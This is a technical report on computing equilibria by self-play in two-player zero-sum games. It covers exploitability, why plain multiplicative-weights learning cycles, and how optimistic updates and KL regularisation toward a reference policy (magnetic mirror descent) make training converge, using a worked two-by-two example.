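# Self-play and regularised equilibrium computation as a route to adversarial robustness

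## Zero-sum games, equilibrium and exploitability

Self-play trains an agent by having it play a game against itself or earlier versions of itself. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, list Go, chess, poker and video games among the fields where it has produced strategies beyond human expertise. Self-play is appealing for robustness because two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, have equilibrium strategies that no opponent can beat in expectation. An agent that learned such a strategy by playing itself would therefore hold up against adversaries it had never met. However, plain self-play tends to cycle around the equilibrium instead of converging to it. The usual remedy is regularisation, which penalises the agent for departing from a reference strategy. This helps training converge, but shifts the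 point it converges to.

### Games and policies

In the smallest interesting case, two players each choose between two actions simultaneously. The table gives the row player's payoff. The column player receives the negative of that number, so the row player tries to maximise it and the column player tries to minimise it.

| | Column plays first action | Column plays second action |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays first action** | 2 | −1 |
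| **Row plays second action** | −1 | 1 |

If the row player always picks the first action, a column player who notices will answer with the second action and collect 1 every time. Always picking the second action is no better, so the row player needs to randomise. Game theorists call a fixed choice of action a pure strategy and a set of probabilities over actions a mixed strategy. Machine learning researchers usually use the word policy, which means a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation the player can distinguish.

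In poker, a game with hidden information, a player sees her own cards and the betting but not her opponent's hand. All the deals that look the same to her form one information state, and her policy must prescribe the same action probabilities in each of them. Information states can also represent simultaneous moves. *OpenSpiel* (Lanctot, Lockhart and colleagues, 2019), which describes a widely used software library for games research, gives the example of rock-paper-scissors in which the first player writes a choice on paper and lays it face down. The second player then faces three possible histories but only one information state. In Go, both players see everything, so every information state contains exactly one history.

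In the two-by-two game each player has a single information state, so a policy is just one number. Let p be the probability that the row player picks the first action, and q the same for the column player. Multiplying out the table gives the row player's expected payoff:

J(p, q) = 0.2 + 5 (p − 0.4)(q − 0.4)

Nearly everything about the game follows from this line.

### Best response, equilibrium and the minimax theorem

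A best response is the policy that earns the most against one fixed opponent policy. If q is above 0.4, the row player's payoff rises with p, so the best response is to always play the first action. If q is below 0.4, the best response is to always play the second. At q = 0.4, every row policy earns 0.2. The same reasoning applies to the column player, with the signs reversed.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies, each a best response to the other. This game has only one, with p and q both equal to 0.4 and a payoff of 0.2 to the row player. We can also find the equilibrium p by making the column player indifferent between its two actions. The row player earns 3p − 1 against the first action and 1 − 2p against the second, and these are equal at p = 0.4. *Zero-Sum Games* (Endriss, 2024) uses this method to derive a general formula for games where both players need to mix. If the payoff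 table has entries A, B in the top row and C, D in the bottom, the value is (AD − BC)/(A − B − C + D), which is 1/5 here. The row player uses the action with the largest possible payoff only 40% of the time, because using it more often would lead the column player to choose the second action, which rules out that payoff.

A policy's guarantee is the lowest expected payoff it earns against any opponent. For the row player, this is the smaller of 3p − 1 and 1 − 2p. Mixing evenly earns 0.5 if the column player always picks the first action and 0 if they always pick the second, so its guarantee is 0. The highest guarantee is 0.2, at p = 0.4.

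The column player wants a ceiling on the row player's payoff, and q = 0.4 holds it to 0.2. So the best floor and the best ceiling coincide. Von Neumann (1928), in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele*, proved that they coincide in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions:

max over p of (min over q of J) = min over q of (max over p of J) = v

This is the minimax theorem, and the number v is the value of the game. The floor obviously cannot exceed the ceiling, but it is surprising that the two are equal. *2-Player Zero-Sum Games and the Minimax Theorem* (Etessami, 2026) gives a short proof that starts from the existence of an equilibrium. Let v be the row player's payoff at some equilibrium. The column player is best responding, so no column action pushes the row player below v against the row player's equilibrium policy, and the row player's best floor is at least v. The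 row player is also best responding, so no row action earns more than v against the column player's equilibrium policy, and the column player's best ceiling is at most v. Since the floor cannot exceed the ceiling, both equal v.

*Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) proves that every finite game has an equilibrium, whatever the number of players. Two-player zero-sum games have two further properties that general games lack. Each player's expected payoff is the same in every equilibrium, as *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) observes. The equilibrium policies are also interchangeable, so if the two players take their policies from different equilibria, the resulting pair is still an equilibrium. It therefore doesn't matter which equilibrium self-play finds, and the agent doesn't need to agree with its future opponent on which one to play.

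Solving a small game doesn't require learning. Maximising v subject to 3p − 1 ≥ v and 1 − 2p ≥ v is a linear program, which standard software solves immediately. Learning becomes attractive when the game has too many information states to write down as a linear program.

### Exploitability

A learned policy will rarely be exactly at equilibrium, so researchers need a measure of how far off it is. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, define the exploitability of a pair of policies π₁ and π₂ as

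½ × [ max over π₁′ of J(π₁′, π₂) − min over π₂′ of J(π₁, π₂′) ]

where J is again the expected payoff to the first player. This is half the sum of what the two players could each gain by switching to a best response, and it is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium.

If both players in the example mix evenly, the row player earns 0.25 on average. Always playing the first action would raise that to 0.5, a gain of 0.25. If the column player instead always played the second action, the row player would earn 0, a gain of 0.25 for the column player. The gains sum to 0.5, and the exploitability is half that, 0.25. Rudolph and colleagues interpret exploitability as what a worst-case opponent earns per game when it takes each seat half the time. Here that opponent would earn 0.5 as row player and 0 as column player, an average of 0.25.

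Each player's gain from switching policies reflects the weakness of the other player's policy. If the row player keeps mixing evenly while the column player moves to the equilibrium policy, q = 0.4, the row player cannot gain by switching, even though its policy is the faulty one. The column player could gain 0.2, and the exploitability is 0.1.

Papers differ on whether exploitability includes the factor of one half. Lanctot and colleagues call the whole sum NashConv and define exploitability as NashConv divided by the number of players. *NashPG* (2025), which presents a regularised learning method, also averages over the two players. But Abe, Sakamoto and Iwasaki (2022), in *Mutation-Driven Follow the Regularized Leader for Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Games*, use "exploitability" for the whole sum, as does *Easy as ABCs* (2024). *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the word to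 each player separately, as the shortfall from the value of the game, and calls the sum the duality gap. The two evenly mixing players would thus have an exploitability of 0.25 under the first definition and 0.5 under the second, while the third would give 0.2 for the row player and 0.3 for the column player. Poker papers sometimes also use a different unit, thousandths of a blind per hand, and *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (2021), a reproduction study, had to convert published results to a single measure before comparing them. In this report, exploitability means half the sum unless noted otherwise.

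### What zero exploitability promises

An agent with zero exploitability earns at least the value of the game from either seat, whatever the opponent does. It can still lose from a disadvantaged seat; in the example, even a perfect column player loses 0.2 per game on average. If the players alternate seats, no opponent can do better than tie with the agent on average. Similarly, an agent with exploitability 0.01 that plays both seats equally often loses at most 0.01 per game on average. Rudolph and colleagues add that in complex games, agents with low but positive exploitability also tend to win reliably in practice. This has been observed in the games people have tried, but no theorem establishes it.

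The equilibrium guarantee applies only to the average payoff. When both players in the example play their equilibrium policies, the row player still loses a unit in 48% of games. An expected payoff of 0.2 is little comfort to someone who plays only once and could not bear to lose, unless the payoffs already reflect how bad that loss would be.

The theorem's guarantee also covers only the game as specified. Suppose the top-left payoff is really 1, but the designer entered 2 by mistake. The true game has value 0, which the row player could secure by mixing evenly, but the policy p = 0.4, computed from the wrong table, guarantees only −0.2. An error in the rules can do more damage than an error in the payoffs. If the column player can see or predict the row player's random draw before choosing, the row player loses 1 every time, whatever p is. The theorem also gives no guarantee against an attacker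 who finds an action that the model left out.

The guarantee holds only for two players with opposed interests. In one of Nash's examples from 1951, two players each receive 1 if their choices match and lose 10 if they don't. Matching on either action is an equilibrium, but if one player follows the first equilibrium and the other follows the second, both lose 10. With three or more players, two who coordinate may push a third below her equilibrium payoff even if the game is zero-sum, because Nash's definition considers only one player deviating at a time.

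Zero exploitability does not guarantee a large profit from weak opponents. In the formula for J, the second term vanishes at p = 0.4, so the row player earns 0.2 against every opponent, even one who always picks the first action. A best response to that opponent would earn 2. Etessami asks students whether they would still play the minimax strategy if they were convinced that the opponent was an idiot, and in this game the answer is not obvious. The example is somewhat extreme, though, because the row player is only guaranteed to earn the same amount against actions that the column player's equilibrium policy uses. If the column player also had a third action that paid the row player 3 in either row, no sensible column player would choose it, and an equilibrium row player would earn 3 from anyone who did. Equilibrium play therefore does punish blunders of this kind, but how much it earns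 from them depends on how many the game allows. Rock-paper-scissors allows none, because its equilibrium mixes evenly over all three actions.

### Gradients, entropy and two trade-offs

Learning algorithms approach equilibrium in small steps. A policy gradient method represents the policy with adjustable parameters, which in large games are the weights of a neural network. It repeatedly adjusts them slightly in the direction that raises the expected payoff, which it estimates from games played. In the example, the slope of the row player's expected payoff is 5(q − 0.4). This depends only on the column player's strategy, which changes during self-play because the column player is also learning.

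Regularisation requires a way to measure how random a policy is, or how far it is from another policy. Entropy measures randomness as the sum over actions of −π(a) ln π(a), where π(a) is the probability of action a. A pure strategy has entropy 0, an even mix of two actions has ln 2, about 0.693, and the equilibrium policy in the example has 0.673. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a distribution x is from another, y, as the sum of x(a) ln(x(a)/y(a)). The equilibrium policy's divergence from an even mix is only 0.020. KL divergence is not symmetric. The divergence of "always the first action" from an even mix is 0.693, but the divergence in the other direction is infinite because the even mix uses an action to which the pure strategy gives probability zero. When y is the even mix, the divergence equals the maximum possible entropy minus the entropy of x, so penalising the divergence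 is equivalent to rewarding entropy.

A regularised learner maximises its payoff minus α times the KL divergence of its policy from a reference policy, where α is the temperature. A high temperature steadies training but usually leaves the final policy further from the Nash equilibrium, and so more exploitable.

The trade-off between guarantee and exploitation has a different origin. Exploitation means earning more than the equilibrium payoff from an opponent who plays badly, whereas exploitability measures the agent's own weakness. Against an opponent who always picks the first action, a row player who moves from p = 0.4 to an even mix earns 0.5 instead of 0.2, but the guarantee drops from 0.2 to 0. Better training does not remove this choice, because even someone who could solve the game exactly, and so had no temperature to set, would have to decide how much of the guarantee to risk for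 a higher payoff against weak opponents.

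## Why plain self-play goes in circles

Suppose both players in the running example start from an even mix. Both use their first action more than 40% of the time, so the row player moves toward its first action and the column player toward its second. Once the column player uses its first action less than 40% of the time, the row player does better by moving toward its second action. Later the column player also reverses direction, and the cycle repeats.

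### Orbits in continuous time

Replicator dynamics, a model from evolutionary biology, describes this chase with infinitely small steps. An action's probability grows in proportion to its current size and to how far its payoff exceeds the policy's average payoff. In the example this gives

dp/dt = 5 p(1 − p)(q − 0.4)

dq/dt = −5 q(1 − q)(p − 0.4)

Let D be the KL divergence of the row player's equilibrium policy from its current policy, plus the same quantity for the column player. The row player's part changes at the rate (p − 0.4)/(p(1 − p)) × dp/dt, which equals 5(p − 0.4)(q − 0.4). The column player's part changes at minus that rate, so D is constant. If both players start from the even mix, D stays at 0.040 and the two policies move in a closed loop around the equilibrium.

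Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, prove a general version of the cycling result for "follow the regularised leader", a family of algorithms that includes replicator dynamics. A player in this family chooses the policy with the highest total past payoff minus a fixed penalty, such as negative entropy. Because the penalty stays fixed while past payoffs accumulate, it smooths the player's reactions without changing the payoffs of the game. This is different from the regularisation that makes self-play converge.

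Their proof combines a conserved quantity like D, which keeps the trajectory bounded, with the fact that the dynamics preserve volume. If we track each player's accumulated payoff differences between actions, their rate of change depends only on the opponent's policy, so a set of starting points keeps its volume as it moves and cannot shrink to a single point. Poincaré's recurrence theorem then implies that almost every trajectory returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. This holds for any choice of penalty, even if the two players use different ones, as long as the game has an interior equilibrium, meaning one that gives every action positive probability. Without one, the probability of every action that no equilibrium uses falls to zero, and play circles among the rest. In that case, play converges only if the game has a single equilibrium and that equilibrium is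 pure.

### Finite steps spiral outward

Real training takes steps of finite size. Multiplicative weights, the finite-step version of replicator dynamics, multiplies each action's probability by exp(η × its payoff), where η is the step size, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. In the example, each round adds 5η(q − 0.4) to the row player's log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and subtracts 5η(p − 0.4) from the column player's.

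D is a bowl-shaped function of the two log-odds, with slopes p − 0.4 and q − 0.4. Each update is at right angles to this gradient, so it runs along the tangent to the current loop. The loop is convex, so a straight step along its tangent ends outside it, and play spirals outward. With η = 0.2, D rises from 0.040 to 0.043 in the first round. One lap takes about 28 rounds, in which p swings between 0.21 and 0.61 and D reaches 0.165 by the end. A smaller η slows the spiral but doesn't stop it. The rise per round shrinks with η², while the number of rounds per lap grows only as 1/η, so the drift per lap is roughly proportional to η.

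*Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey and Piliouras, 2018) proves that, under multiplicative weights in any zero-sum game with an interior equilibrium, the divergence from equilibrium does not fall and play moves toward the boundary, where some actions have almost no probability. The result also covers other follow-the-regularised-leader algorithms and some step sizes that shrink over time. *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games* (Cheung, 2018) reaches the same conclusion for any constant step size.

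These results assume full feedback, meaning that after each round a player learns what each of its actions would have earned on average against the opponent's current policy. Learning from randomly sampled actions instead doesn't help. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) shows that when players do this in games like the example, the expected time to return to a region around the equilibrium after leaving it is infinite. The policy that plain self-play ends with therefore depends on when training stops, and longer training can make it worse.

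### Why the average still converges

The average of all the policies along the way behaves much better. A player's regret after T rounds is the extra total payoff that the best fixed policy would have earned against the same sequence of opponent policies:

R_row = max over p′ of Σ J(p′, q_t) − Σ J(p_t, q_t)

R_col = Σ J(p_t, q_t) − min over q′ of Σ J(p_t, q′)

When we add the two, the payoffs actually earned cancel. Since J is linear in each player's policy, the sum of J(p′, q_t) over all rounds is T times J(p′, q̄), where q̄ is the column player's average policy. The same applies to the row player's average p̄, so

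max over p′ of J(p′, q̄) − min over q′ of J(p̄, q′) = (R_row + R_col)/T

The left side is twice the exploitability of the average policies. If both regrets grow more slowly than T, that exploitability goes to zero, even if the individual policies keep swinging. With a suitably shrinking step size, multiplicative weights keeps regret on the order of √T against any opponent, so exploitability falls at least as fast as 1/√T. In the example, the 28 policies of the first lap average to p = 0.386 and q = 0.416, with an exploitability of 0.044. The policies at the end of the lap have an exploitability of 0.50, twice that of the even mix.

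Averaging is easy when a policy is a table of probabilities, but awkward when it is a neural network. A network's output is not linear in its weights, so averaging the weights of two networks does not average their policies. In a sequential game, even averaging the action probabilities separately in each information state gives the wrong result, because a policy that rarely reaches a state should count for less there. A correct method is to save many snapshots of the network, draw one at the start of each game and play it to the end, but the snapshots take up memory. The alternative is to train another network to imitate all past play, which adds errors. *Last-iterate Convergence in Extensive-Form Games* (Lee, Kroer and Luo, 2021) cites this difficulty as a reason to want the last iterate to converge, and points to Deep CFR, a poker method that needed a separate network to approximate the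 average.

### Fictitious play, double oracle and counterfactual regret minimisation

In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, each player best-responds in every round to the average of the opponent's past play. Julia Robinson proved in the same year that the averages converge to equilibrium in zero-sum games. The policies played in each round are typically pure and keep switching, so again only the average is safe to use. Each round also requires computing a best response, which in a large game means a full run of reinforcement learning.

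Double oracle instead keeps a list of policies for each player. It repeatedly solves the game restricted to those lists, finds each player's best response to that solution among all policies in the full game, and adds it to that player's list. In the example, suppose both players start with only their first action. The column player's best response is its second action, so it adds that action to its list. The row player now faces that second action and adds its own second action. The lists then contain the whole game, so the next solution is the equilibrium.

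Policy Space Response Oracles (PSRO) extends this to large games by training the best responses with reinforcement learning and estimating the restricted game's payoffs from matches between the listed policies. It therefore needs only the ability to play the game many times, not a table of payoffs. Like double oracle in the example, it may have to add every pure strategy. *Self-Play PSRO* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives a six-action version of rock-paper-scissors whose equilibrium mixes evenly over all six, so any method that adds only pure strategies must find all of them. Exploitability can also rise by an arbitrary amount between iterations before the algorithm finishes, and in a large game it may never finish. An earlier variant, Anytime PSRO, prevents these rises up to approximation error but doesn't guarantee that exploitability falls. In each iteration, Self-Play PSRO adds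 a mixed policy alongside the best responses, which is the time-average of a policy trained by self-play.

Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), the standard method for poker, applies the regret argument separately in each information state. For each action, it keeps a running total of how much more that action would have earned than the policy it used, weighting payoffs in each state by the probability that the opponent's and chance's moves lead there. It then plays the actions with positive totals in proportion to those totals, a rule called regret matching. Regret matching reacts more sharply than multiplicative weights. From the even mix in the example, the row player's totals are +0.25 for the first action and −0.25 for the second, so regret matching plays the first action with certainty in the next round, whereas multiplicative weights with η = 0.2 only moves p to 0.525.

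Regret matching is appealing partly because it has no step size to tune. However, basic CFR must traverse the whole game tree, and its guarantee covers only the average policy. Lee and colleagues show that the last iterate can fail to converge, though they note that in limit hold'em poker the final policy of one variant, CFR+, was better than its average. *Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence* (Zhang, Anagnostides and Sandholm, 2026) presents a version without tuning parameters whose average converges at rate 1/T instead of 1/√T, again with full feedback. The paper also proves that the best policy found during training improves at rate 1/√T, but using that policy requires identifying it.

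### Optimistic updates

A small change to multiplicative weights makes the last iterate converge without any penalty. Plain multiplicative weights responds to the opponent's latest policy, but the opponent has moved by the time the response takes effect. The optimistic version extrapolates by replacing the latest payoffs u_t with 2u_t − u_{t−1}. In the example, this turns each step slightly inward, which is enough to reverse the spiral. The table compares both versions after 28 updates from the even mix, with η = 0.2.

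| Policies | p | q | D | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.040 | 0.25 |
| Plain, last iterate | 0.609 | 0.594 | 0.165 | 0.50 |
| Plain, average of the lap | 0.386 | 0.416 | 0.001 | 0.04 |
| Optimistic, last iterate | 0.463 | 0.408 | 0.008 | 0.07 |

*Last-Iterate Convergence* (Daskalakis and Panageas, 2018) proved that optimistic multiplicative weights converges in zero-sum games with a unique equilibrium. Lee and colleagues extended last-iterate convergence to sequential games such as poker, for a range of optimistic methods.

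The speed of convergence depends heavily on the game. Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?*, prove that D falls under the optimistic update, but by very little when the policies are close to the boundary. Even a large change in log-odds barely changes the probabilities there, so the correction has little effect. If δ is the smallest probability in the equilibrium, the number of rounds needed can grow exponentially in 1/δ, and they show that no better analysis can remove this dependence. Cai, Farina and others (2024) had already shown that for any number of rounds, there is a two-by-two game in which the last iterate is still a fixed distance from equilibrium. Equilibria with rare but necessary actions, such as an occasional bluff, are therefore hard for this method to reach.

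All of these guarantees assume exact payoffs for every action. A deep learning agent has only estimates from sampled games, and optimistic methods tend to do worse with noisy payoffs.

### Turning the average into the last iterate

*From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives a way to get last-iterate convergence from any algorithm whose average converges. Each player runs the algorithm privately but plays the running average of its outputs. The algorithm's next update requires the payoffs the player would have observed if both players had played their latest outputs instead of their averages. Because payoffs are linear, the player can recover these by multiplying the payoffs observed in round t by t and subtracting the payoffs recovered for all earlier rounds. The private algorithm therefore runs exactly as it would have on its own, and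 the policies played converge because they are its running averages.

Applying this to optimistic multiplicative weights gives a last-iterate error of order log d/T, where d is the number of actions and T is the number of rounds. The guarantee holds at every round, so the length of training doesn't have to be chosen in advance, but it requires full feedback. With bandit feedback, where a player sees only the payoff of the action it took, the players must hold each policy fixed for many rounds to estimate the missing payoffs, and the error shrinks only at a rate of roughly T^(−1/5). Halving the error then takes about 32 times as many rounds.

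For tabular games, this largely removes the distinction between the two kinds of convergence. It helps much less with neural networks, because the players still have to compute the running average, which was the original difficulty. Recovering the payoffs also requires both players to follow the scheme, though Cai and colleagues describe a fallback to a standard low-regret algorithm if the opponent does not.

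### Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamics

Zhang and Stella (2026), in *Teaching an Old Dynamics New Tricks*, make the most direct case against regularisation. A regularised learner needs a penalty strength and often a schedule for updating the reference policy, and they argue that both are hard to tune when the payoffs are unknown or change during training. They propose returning to the Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamics, a classical model that converges in zero-sum games with no penalty:

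dπ(a)/dt = [u(a) − ū]₊ − π(a) × Σ over a′ of [u(a′) − ū]₊

Here u(a) is the payoff of action a, ū is the policy's average payoff, and [·]₊ replaces negative numbers with zero. Unlike in replicator dynamics, an action's growth does not depend on already having a high probability. In the example, p rises at a speed proportional to (1 − p)² and falls at a speed proportional to p². At p = 0.8 those factors are 0.04 and 0.64, compared with 0.16 in both directions under replicator dynamics. The policy therefore moves toward the boundary more slowly than it moves away, which turns the orbit into an inward spiral.

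Their theorems allow noisy feedback, but the player must receive an unbiased payoff estimate for every action, not just the one it took. With persistent noise, the policies settle near the equilibrium rather than at it, and the bound on the remaining error grows with the noise. In experiments on rock-paper-scissors with changing payoffs, the new method recovered quickly after each change, while no single setting of a competing regularised method worked well across all patterns of change. When the payoffs stayed fixed, the competing method sometimes ended closer to equilibrium.

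The argument about tuning is strongest for games that change during training. For a fixed game, it is less clear that the new method is easier to use. It removes the penalty's hyperparameters, but its neural version still requires choosing a separate step size for each of three networks and an interval between policy updates. The method was tested only on Kuhn and Leduc poker, which are small enough to solve exactly, so the tests don't show how it would perform in games where tuning takes a lot of compute.

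## Regularising toward a fixed reference policy

A KL penalty toward a reference policy changes the game's payoffs, whereas averaging and optimistic updates change only how the players learn. The penalised game has exactly one equilibrium, and a simple update converges to it at a known rate.

### The regularised game

Let x be the row player's policy and ρ its reference policy, and let y and σ be the same for the column player. The row player maximises, and the column player minimises,

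J(x, y) − α KL(x, ρ) + α KL(y, σ)

where J is the expected payoff in the original game and α is the temperature. The game is still zero-sum, because each player's penalty counts as a gain for the other.

Suppose the column player's policy is fixed, and let u(a) be what action a earns against it. At the row player's best response, moving a little probability from one action to another must bring no gain, so u(a) − α ln(x(a)/ρ(a)) has to be the same for every action. Solving for x gives

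x(a) ∝ ρ(a) exp(u(a)/α)

This is a softmax rule. The player starts from the reference probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows with the action's payoff. If one action earns α more than another, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of e, about 2.7. At a very high temperature the player nearly copies the reference, and as the temperature falls toward zero it approaches a best response. At any positive temperature, it gives some probability to every action the reference uses.

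A regularised equilibrium is a pair of policies that both satisfy this rule. When the references are even mixes, the pair is a quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995 as a model of imperfect decision-makers, who choose better actions more often but don't always choose the best one. The 2023 survey *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* describes it as an extension of Nash equilibrium to bounded rationality. Here it is mostly of interest for computation. The reference can also be another policy, such as one that imitates human players.

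In the running example with even references and α = 1, the equilibrium is p = 0.489 and q = 0.391. Against q = 0.391, the row player earns 0.173 with its first action and 0.218 with its second. This difference is small compared with the temperature, so the row player stays close to an even mix. Against p = 0.489, the column player loses 0.466 with its first action and 0.023 with its second, and this larger difference pulls q well below one half.

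### Why there is a single solution

The original game makes learners circle because the two players' incentives cancel. We can see this by collecting the directions in which each player's loss increases into one vector:

G(p, q) = ( −5(q − 0.4), 5(p − 0.4) )

For any two points z = (p, q) and z′ = (p′, q′), the dot product of the change in G and the change in position is −5(q − q′)(p − p′) + 5(p − p′)(q − q′), which is zero. G is monotone if this product is never negative. Zero is the borderline case, where nothing pushes the players toward the equilibrium or away from it.

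The penalty adds α ln(p/(1 − p)) to the first component and α ln(q/(1 − q)) to the second. The slope of ln(p/(1 − p)) is 1/(p(1 − p)), which is at least 4, so the same product is now at least 4α[(p − p′)² + (q − q′)²]. This makes G strongly monotone. Both components are zero at an equilibrium of the regularised game, so if there were two equilibria, the product between them would be zero and the two points would have to coincide. The argument works for any α above zero and any payoff table, even if the original game has many Nash equilibria.

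### Magnetic mirror descent

Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria, and Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, turn this property into a learning rule called magnetic mirror descent. They call the reference policy the magnet. In each round, both players simultaneously choose the policy π that maximises

Σ π(a) u_t(a) − α KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) KL(π, π_t)

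The first term is the expected payoff against the opponent's current policy. The second is the pull toward the magnet, and it belongs to the game being solved. The third discourages large moves away from the current policy π_t. It only controls the size of the step and has no effect on where play settles, since it vanishes once the policy stops changing. The maximiser has a closed form:

π_{t+1}(a) ∝ [ π_t(a) × ρ(a)^(αη) × exp(η u_t(a)) ]^(1/(1+αη))

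With α = 0 this is multiplicative weights. With an even magnet, the row player's log-odds in the example change from ℓ to

(ℓ + 5η(q − 0.4)) / (1 + ηα)

Each round therefore multiplies the weight of all earlier payoffs by 1/(1 + ηα), so a payoff from k rounds ago has (1 + ηα)^(−k) of its original weight. Multiplicative weights never discounts old payoffs, so its policy is still affected by policies that the opponent abandoned long ago.

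Let D now denote the KL divergence of the regularised equilibrium from the current policies, summed over both players. Sokota and colleagues prove that if η ≤ α/L², each round multiplies D by at most 1/(1 + ηα). For a payoff table, L can be the largest absolute entry, which is 2 in the example.

In the proof, strong monotonicity pulls the players toward the solution with a strength proportional to ηα. But each player responds to the opponent's policy from before the step, which has changed by the time the step is complete. Excluding the part that the third term of the objective absorbs, the resulting error is at most proportional to η²L². The pull outweighs this error when η²L² ≤ ηα, which is the condition on the step size.

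At the largest allowed step, η = α/L², each round divides D by at least 1 + α²/L². Reducing D by a factor of K therefore takes at most ln K / ln(1 + α²/L²) rounds. When α is small, this bound is about (L²/α²) ln K, so halving the temperature roughly quadruples it.

This dependence on α² is partly a property of the update itself. Near the equilibrium of the example, a step of plain multiplicative weights multiplies D by about 1 + 1.44η², so plain self-play spirals outward. The magnet divides D by (1 + ηα)². For small α, D therefore shrinks only if η is below about 1.4α. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.2, the players would keep circling despite the penalty. The best choice is η ≈ 0.7α, and even then D falls by a fraction of only about 0.7α² per round. The theorem allows only η = 0.25α, which is smaller than necessary here. In their experiments, Sokota and colleagues also saw faster convergence with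 step sizes larger than the theorem permits.

The constant L can be smaller than the largest entry, because adding the same number to every payoff doesn't affect play. Subtracting 0.5 from each entry of the example lowers L from 2 to 1.5. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) proves nearly the same contraction for a game whose actions are written responses and whose payoff is the probability that a judge prefers one response to the other. Those payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so subtracting 1/2 from each gives L = 1/2 and α/L² = 4α. When the temperature is low, the paper's condition allows almost exactly this step size.

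### Poker and other sequential games

In a sequential game, a player's expected payoff is not linear in its action probabilities, because those probabilities multiply along each path through the game. Sokota and colleagues restore linearity by representing a policy as the products of the player's own action probabilities along each possible sequence of its actions. They also weight the entropy in each information state by the probability that the player's own actions lead there. With these changes the theorem still holds, and play converges exponentially fast to the quantal response equilibrium of the whole game.

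The update is easier to use in most reinforcement learning systems, and to combine with neural networks, when it is applied separately in each information state, using estimates of what each action is worth there. The fixed points of this version are agent quantal response equilibria, where the softmax rule holds in every information state separately. No theorem shows that this version converges, but in experiments with η = α/10 it converged in all four small games tested: Kuhn poker, Leduc poker, a reduced version of the board game Hex with hidden stones, and Liar's Dice with four-sided dice. The distance to the solution sometimes rose but fell at a roughly exponential rate over longer periods.

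### The price in exploitability

The regularised equilibrium is a best response for both players only once the penalty is included. With an even reference, the penalty amounts to an entropy bonus, αH. Since the row player's policy x* is optimal with the bonus, any other policy x′ satisfies

J(x′, y*) − J(x*, y*) ≤ α [ H(x*) − H(x′) ] ≤ α ln n

where n is the row player's number of actions, because entropy lies between 0 and ln n. The left side is what the row player could gain by switching policies in the original game. The column player, with m actions, can gain at most α ln m by the same argument. Halving the sum of the two gains gives

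exploitability ≤ α (ln n + ln m) / 2

In the example, this is 0.69α. The bound grows with the logarithm of the number of actions, so it is only ten times larger for a game with a thousand actions per player than for a game with two.

If the reference is not uniform, ln(1/ρ_min) replaces ln n, where ρ_min is the smallest probability the reference gives any action. If that probability is one in a million, the constant is about 14. If it is zero, the bound is infinite and the learner can never discover that action.

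The table shows both sides of the trade-off for the example. The last column gives the number of rounds after which the theorem guarantees that D is a thousand times smaller, using L = 2 and the largest step size the theorem allows.

| Temperature α | p | q | Exploitability | Bound | Step size η | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.489 | 0.391 | 0.098 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 31 |
| 0.1 | 0.409 | 0.393 | 0.016 | 0.069 | 0.025 | 2,767 |
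| 0.01 | 0.4008 | 0.3992 | 0.0016 | 0.0069 | 0.0025 | about 276,000 |

At the two lower temperatures, the true exploitability is about a quarter of the bound. It falls in proportion to α, while the number of rounds grows with 1/α², so reducing exploitability tenfold takes about a hundred times as many rounds. The average policy of multiplicative weights needs a similar increase in rounds, but the magnet removes the need to compute an average.

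Exploitability is also an average over the two seats, which can hide a large weakness in one of them. At α = 1, the row player's guarantee falls from 0.2 to 0.02, while the column player's ceiling rises only from 0.2 to 0.218.

Combining the penalty with optimistic updates reduces the number of rounds needed at low temperatures. *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization* (Cen, Wei and Chi, 2021) analyses two such methods for payoff tables. Extrapolating the opponent's next move removes the outward drift, so the step size no longer has to shrink with the temperature. For payoffs no larger than 1, the survey gives a contraction factor of 1 − ηα, with η as large as 1/4 when α is at most 1. The number of rounds then grows with 1/α instead of 1/α². Cen and colleagues set the temperature in proportion to the accuracy they want. Their results don't require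 a unique Nash equilibrium, unlike the classic results for optimistic multiplicative weights.

However, Sokota and colleagues found that magnetic mirror descent was faster than both optimistic methods on payoff tables taken from the board game Diplomacy, with each method using the largest step size its theory allowed. The optimistic methods do two updates per round, and one of them also needs two evaluations of the payoffs. Because they scale better as the temperature α falls, they must eventually become faster, but at moderate temperatures the simpler magnetic mirror descent may well be faster.

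### Lowering the temperature during training

A learner can try to get both speed and accuracy by annealing, which means starting with a high temperature α and lowering it. With exact payoffs in a single-step game, the learner can anneal in stages by running at one temperature until it is close to the solution, halving the temperature, and continuing from there. The theorem applies to each stage because α is fixed within it, and the exploitability at the end of each stage falls toward zero as α does.

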